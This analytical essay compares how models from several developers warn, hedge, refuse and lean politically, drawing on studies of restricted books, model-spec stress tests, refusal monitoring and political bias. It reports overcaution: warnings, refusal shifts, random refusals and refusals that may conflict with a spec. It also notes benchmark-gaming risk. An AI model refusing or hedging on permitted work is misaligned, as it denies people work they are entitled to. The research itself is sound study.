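There is less evidence on hedging than on slant. In *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books*, Yu, Knox and Wang (2026) asked six models 17 questions about each of 400 books, half of which had drawn formal complaints to US schools or libraries. A program searched the answers for warnings, such as "mature content", and for hesitation, such as "it depends on" or "consider whether".

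| Model | Warnings, restricted books | Warnings, other books | Hesitation, restricted books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 51.9% | 39.1% | 10.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47.9% | 32.6% | 11.0% |
| GPT-4o | 46.3% | 36.3% | 19.8% |
| Qwen-Plus | 42.0% | 32.6% | 11.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41.5% | 30.1% | 12.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.7% | 29.3% | 11.2% |

The models refused outright in only 30 of 40,800 answers. Yu and colleagues divide them into three styles, which they call direct warning (Claude, Gemini and Grok), conditional hedging (GPT-4o) and moderate warning (DeepSeek and Qwen). The results only partly support this grouping. Claude is in the direct-warning group although it warned least of all six models, and its figures are closer to Qwen's than to Grok's. GPT-4o does stand out, since it hesitated nearly twice as often as the others. But it is also the only model in the study from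 2024, so its age may explain the difference just as well as its developer does.

All six models warned more often about restricted books than about other books, and Yu and colleagues suggest that this reflects a "convergent design philosophy". Their questions could explain some of the difference. The biggest gap, 19 percentage points, came from a prompt asking why a book "has been challenged or restricted in some places". A purely factual answer about a restricted book would often contain a phrase such as "sexually explicit", which the program used to detect warnings could count as one. When the prompt asked directly for the most controversial scenes, the models warned about both kinds of book and the gap disappeared.

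### When two values conflict

Models differ more when a request forces them to choose between two values. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of more than 3,000 values and had language models write requests in which the paired values conflict. In one request, a user asks for a paragraph without caveats promising the board that moving to the cloud will "definitely" halve IT costs.

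Twelve models answered about 300,000 scenarios. Five were from Anthropic and five from OpenAI, and the other two were Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. For each value, Claude Opus 4 described a range of possible answers from 0 (strongly against the value) to 6 (strongly for it), then scored each model's answer by matching it to a point in that range. Disagreement is the standard deviation of the twelve scores. At least one pair of models disagreed in over 220,000 scenarios, and most of the models disagreed in over 70,000.

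Claude models tended to favour ethical responsibility and intellectual integrity, OpenAI's favoured efficiency and professional excellence, and Gemini and Grok favoured emotional depth and critical thinking. On other values, such as business effectiveness, models differed by a factor of up to 4.5, with no clear pattern by developer. The study included only one model each from Google and xAI, so its results can't show whether those models are typical of their developers. The scenarios were designed to cause disagreement, so the 70,000 figure is weak evidence of how often models differ on ordinary questions.

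The most direct evidence on whether shared aims produce shared behaviour comes from comparing OpenAI's models with each other. The five models follow the same Model Spec, but they disagreed strongly in more than 26,000 scenarios. In 82.1% of a sample of 1,000 of these scenarios, graders found at least one answer that broke or might have broken the Spec, compared with 23.9% of scenarios chosen at random. The graders often interpreted the rules differently, and any two of them agreed on about 70% of answers. If models can differ this much under one company's document, similar documents at two companies are even less of a guarantee that their models will behave alike.

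Models can also agree with one another but depart from the Spec. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues see this as a conflict with the Spec's instruction to present views from anywhere on the opinion spectrum. Others would see the refusals as avoiding false balance.

### What happens over time

Showing that models are converging requires repeated measurements, which are rare. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) built AI Watchman, which asks models every two weeks to repeat about 3,100 Wikipedia pages on social issues and records which ones they refuse. Their results cover two developers, OpenAI and DeepSeek, from July to September 2025.

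Refusal rates changed without any announcement in the two weeks between 18 August and 1 September. GPT-4.1 went from refusing 20% of pages on Israel's global image to refusing 60%, and GPT-5 went from refusing no pages on abortion to refusing 20%. These percentages make the changes look larger than they are, because each topic has only about ten pages. GPT-5's increase came from two pages.

Refusals also vary by chance. Dai and colleagues reran a page on anti-abortion movements 100 times, and GPT-4.1, which had not refused it before, refused 75 times. About 70% of GPT-4.1's refusals cited the length of the text, so not every refusal was about the subject. A useful record would need each question to be asked many times on each date.

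AI Watchman doesn't track hedging, and nothing similar appears to track it across developers. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) cites two longitudinal studies from 2026, but both concern political bias. The closest record is Anthropic's count of how often successive Claude models acknowledge opposing views, but it covers only one company. Public data therefore can't reliably show whether all developers' models have started hedging more on contested questions over the past two years.

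### Alike without shared aims

Models from different developers tend to lean left, which is hard to attribute to intention because some of those developers wanted a neutral or conservative model. In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) gave six models Swedish writing tasks on 107 political proposals before the country's 2026 election. Across 148,302 answers, every model was closest to the Social Democrats. In the *Post*'s test, even Grok leaned left more often than not, as did Arya, a chatbot that the company Gab positions as conservative. Stray and colleagues also found that most default answers won more approval from liberals.

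Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, asked nine models from six developers about 24 issues, many of them international. In their table, all nine models take the same side on 11 issues, although they report 8 in the text. If each developer's models had shared a side picked at random with even odds, all six developers would have agreed on an average of 24 × 2 × (1/2)⁶ = 0.75 issues. Some of the agreement is unsurprising, since one question was whether women should have equal rights. Many prompts also offered two sides to choose from, which left little room for a balanced answer.

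The obvious explanation for similarities between models is shared training data, because developers all train on large amounts of public web text. Alali and colleagues found that models tended to support the side whose language the prompt used, which they take as a sign that some positions come from pretraining. But training data doesn't determine every position. DeepSeek took China's side on all five questions about China, while most of the other models opposed China's side on most of them.

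Imitation could also make models alike. A developer can fine-tune a model on another model's answers, or reward it based on another model's grades, and it will pick up some of that model's manner along with its knowledge. Harris and colleagues' experiment with slanted answers from Claude showed how easily models pick up political style this way. Developers can also copy other models unintentionally, since the web now contains many chatbot answers. Sharing a base model has a similar effect. Palmyra x6 is a further-trained version of another developer's GLM-5.2, and the two scored 80.6% and 81.5% on a test of truthfulness.

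Common benchmarks also make models more alike, but more slowly. The right-or-wrong grading that Kalai and colleagues criticise pushes all competing developers towards models that guess. A shared test of balance could make models more alike too. Harris and colleagues took the categories and task types for their training prompts from Anthropic's published test, then used the same test to measure the result. A developer who did this could raise its score without making its model more balanced on anything outside the test.

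### Telling the causes apart

Yu et al. and Zhang et al. both acknowledge that the patterns they found could come from pretraining data or from later training. Researchers can't tell which by studying finished models, because all the possible causes have already acted on them. But when and where the similarity appears should depend on its cause.

| Cause | Prediction | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Common training data | Models already lean the same way before post-training | Compare each base model with its finished version |
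| Imitation | A model shares another's odd phrases and mistakes, not just its balance | Train one base model with and without the other model's answers |
| Common benchmarks | Models are alike on the benchmark's topics and tasks, and less so elsewhere | Use new topics that no developer has seen |
| Shared training aims | Likeness appears during post-training and extends to new topics | Retrain with one principle removed and see what changes |

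For the first test, researchers would have to measure a base model's leanings by showing it a few sample exchanges or comparing the probabilities it gives to opposing statements. Recent base models may also have been trained on chatbot answers from the web, so the effects of imitation could be mistaken for those of shared training data. Including base models trained on text from before ChatGPT's release in late 2022 would help to distinguish the two.

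Outsiders can already do much of this with open models whose developers publish the base version. For Claude and GPT-5.5, only Anthropic and OpenAI have the earlier versions needed for the comparison.
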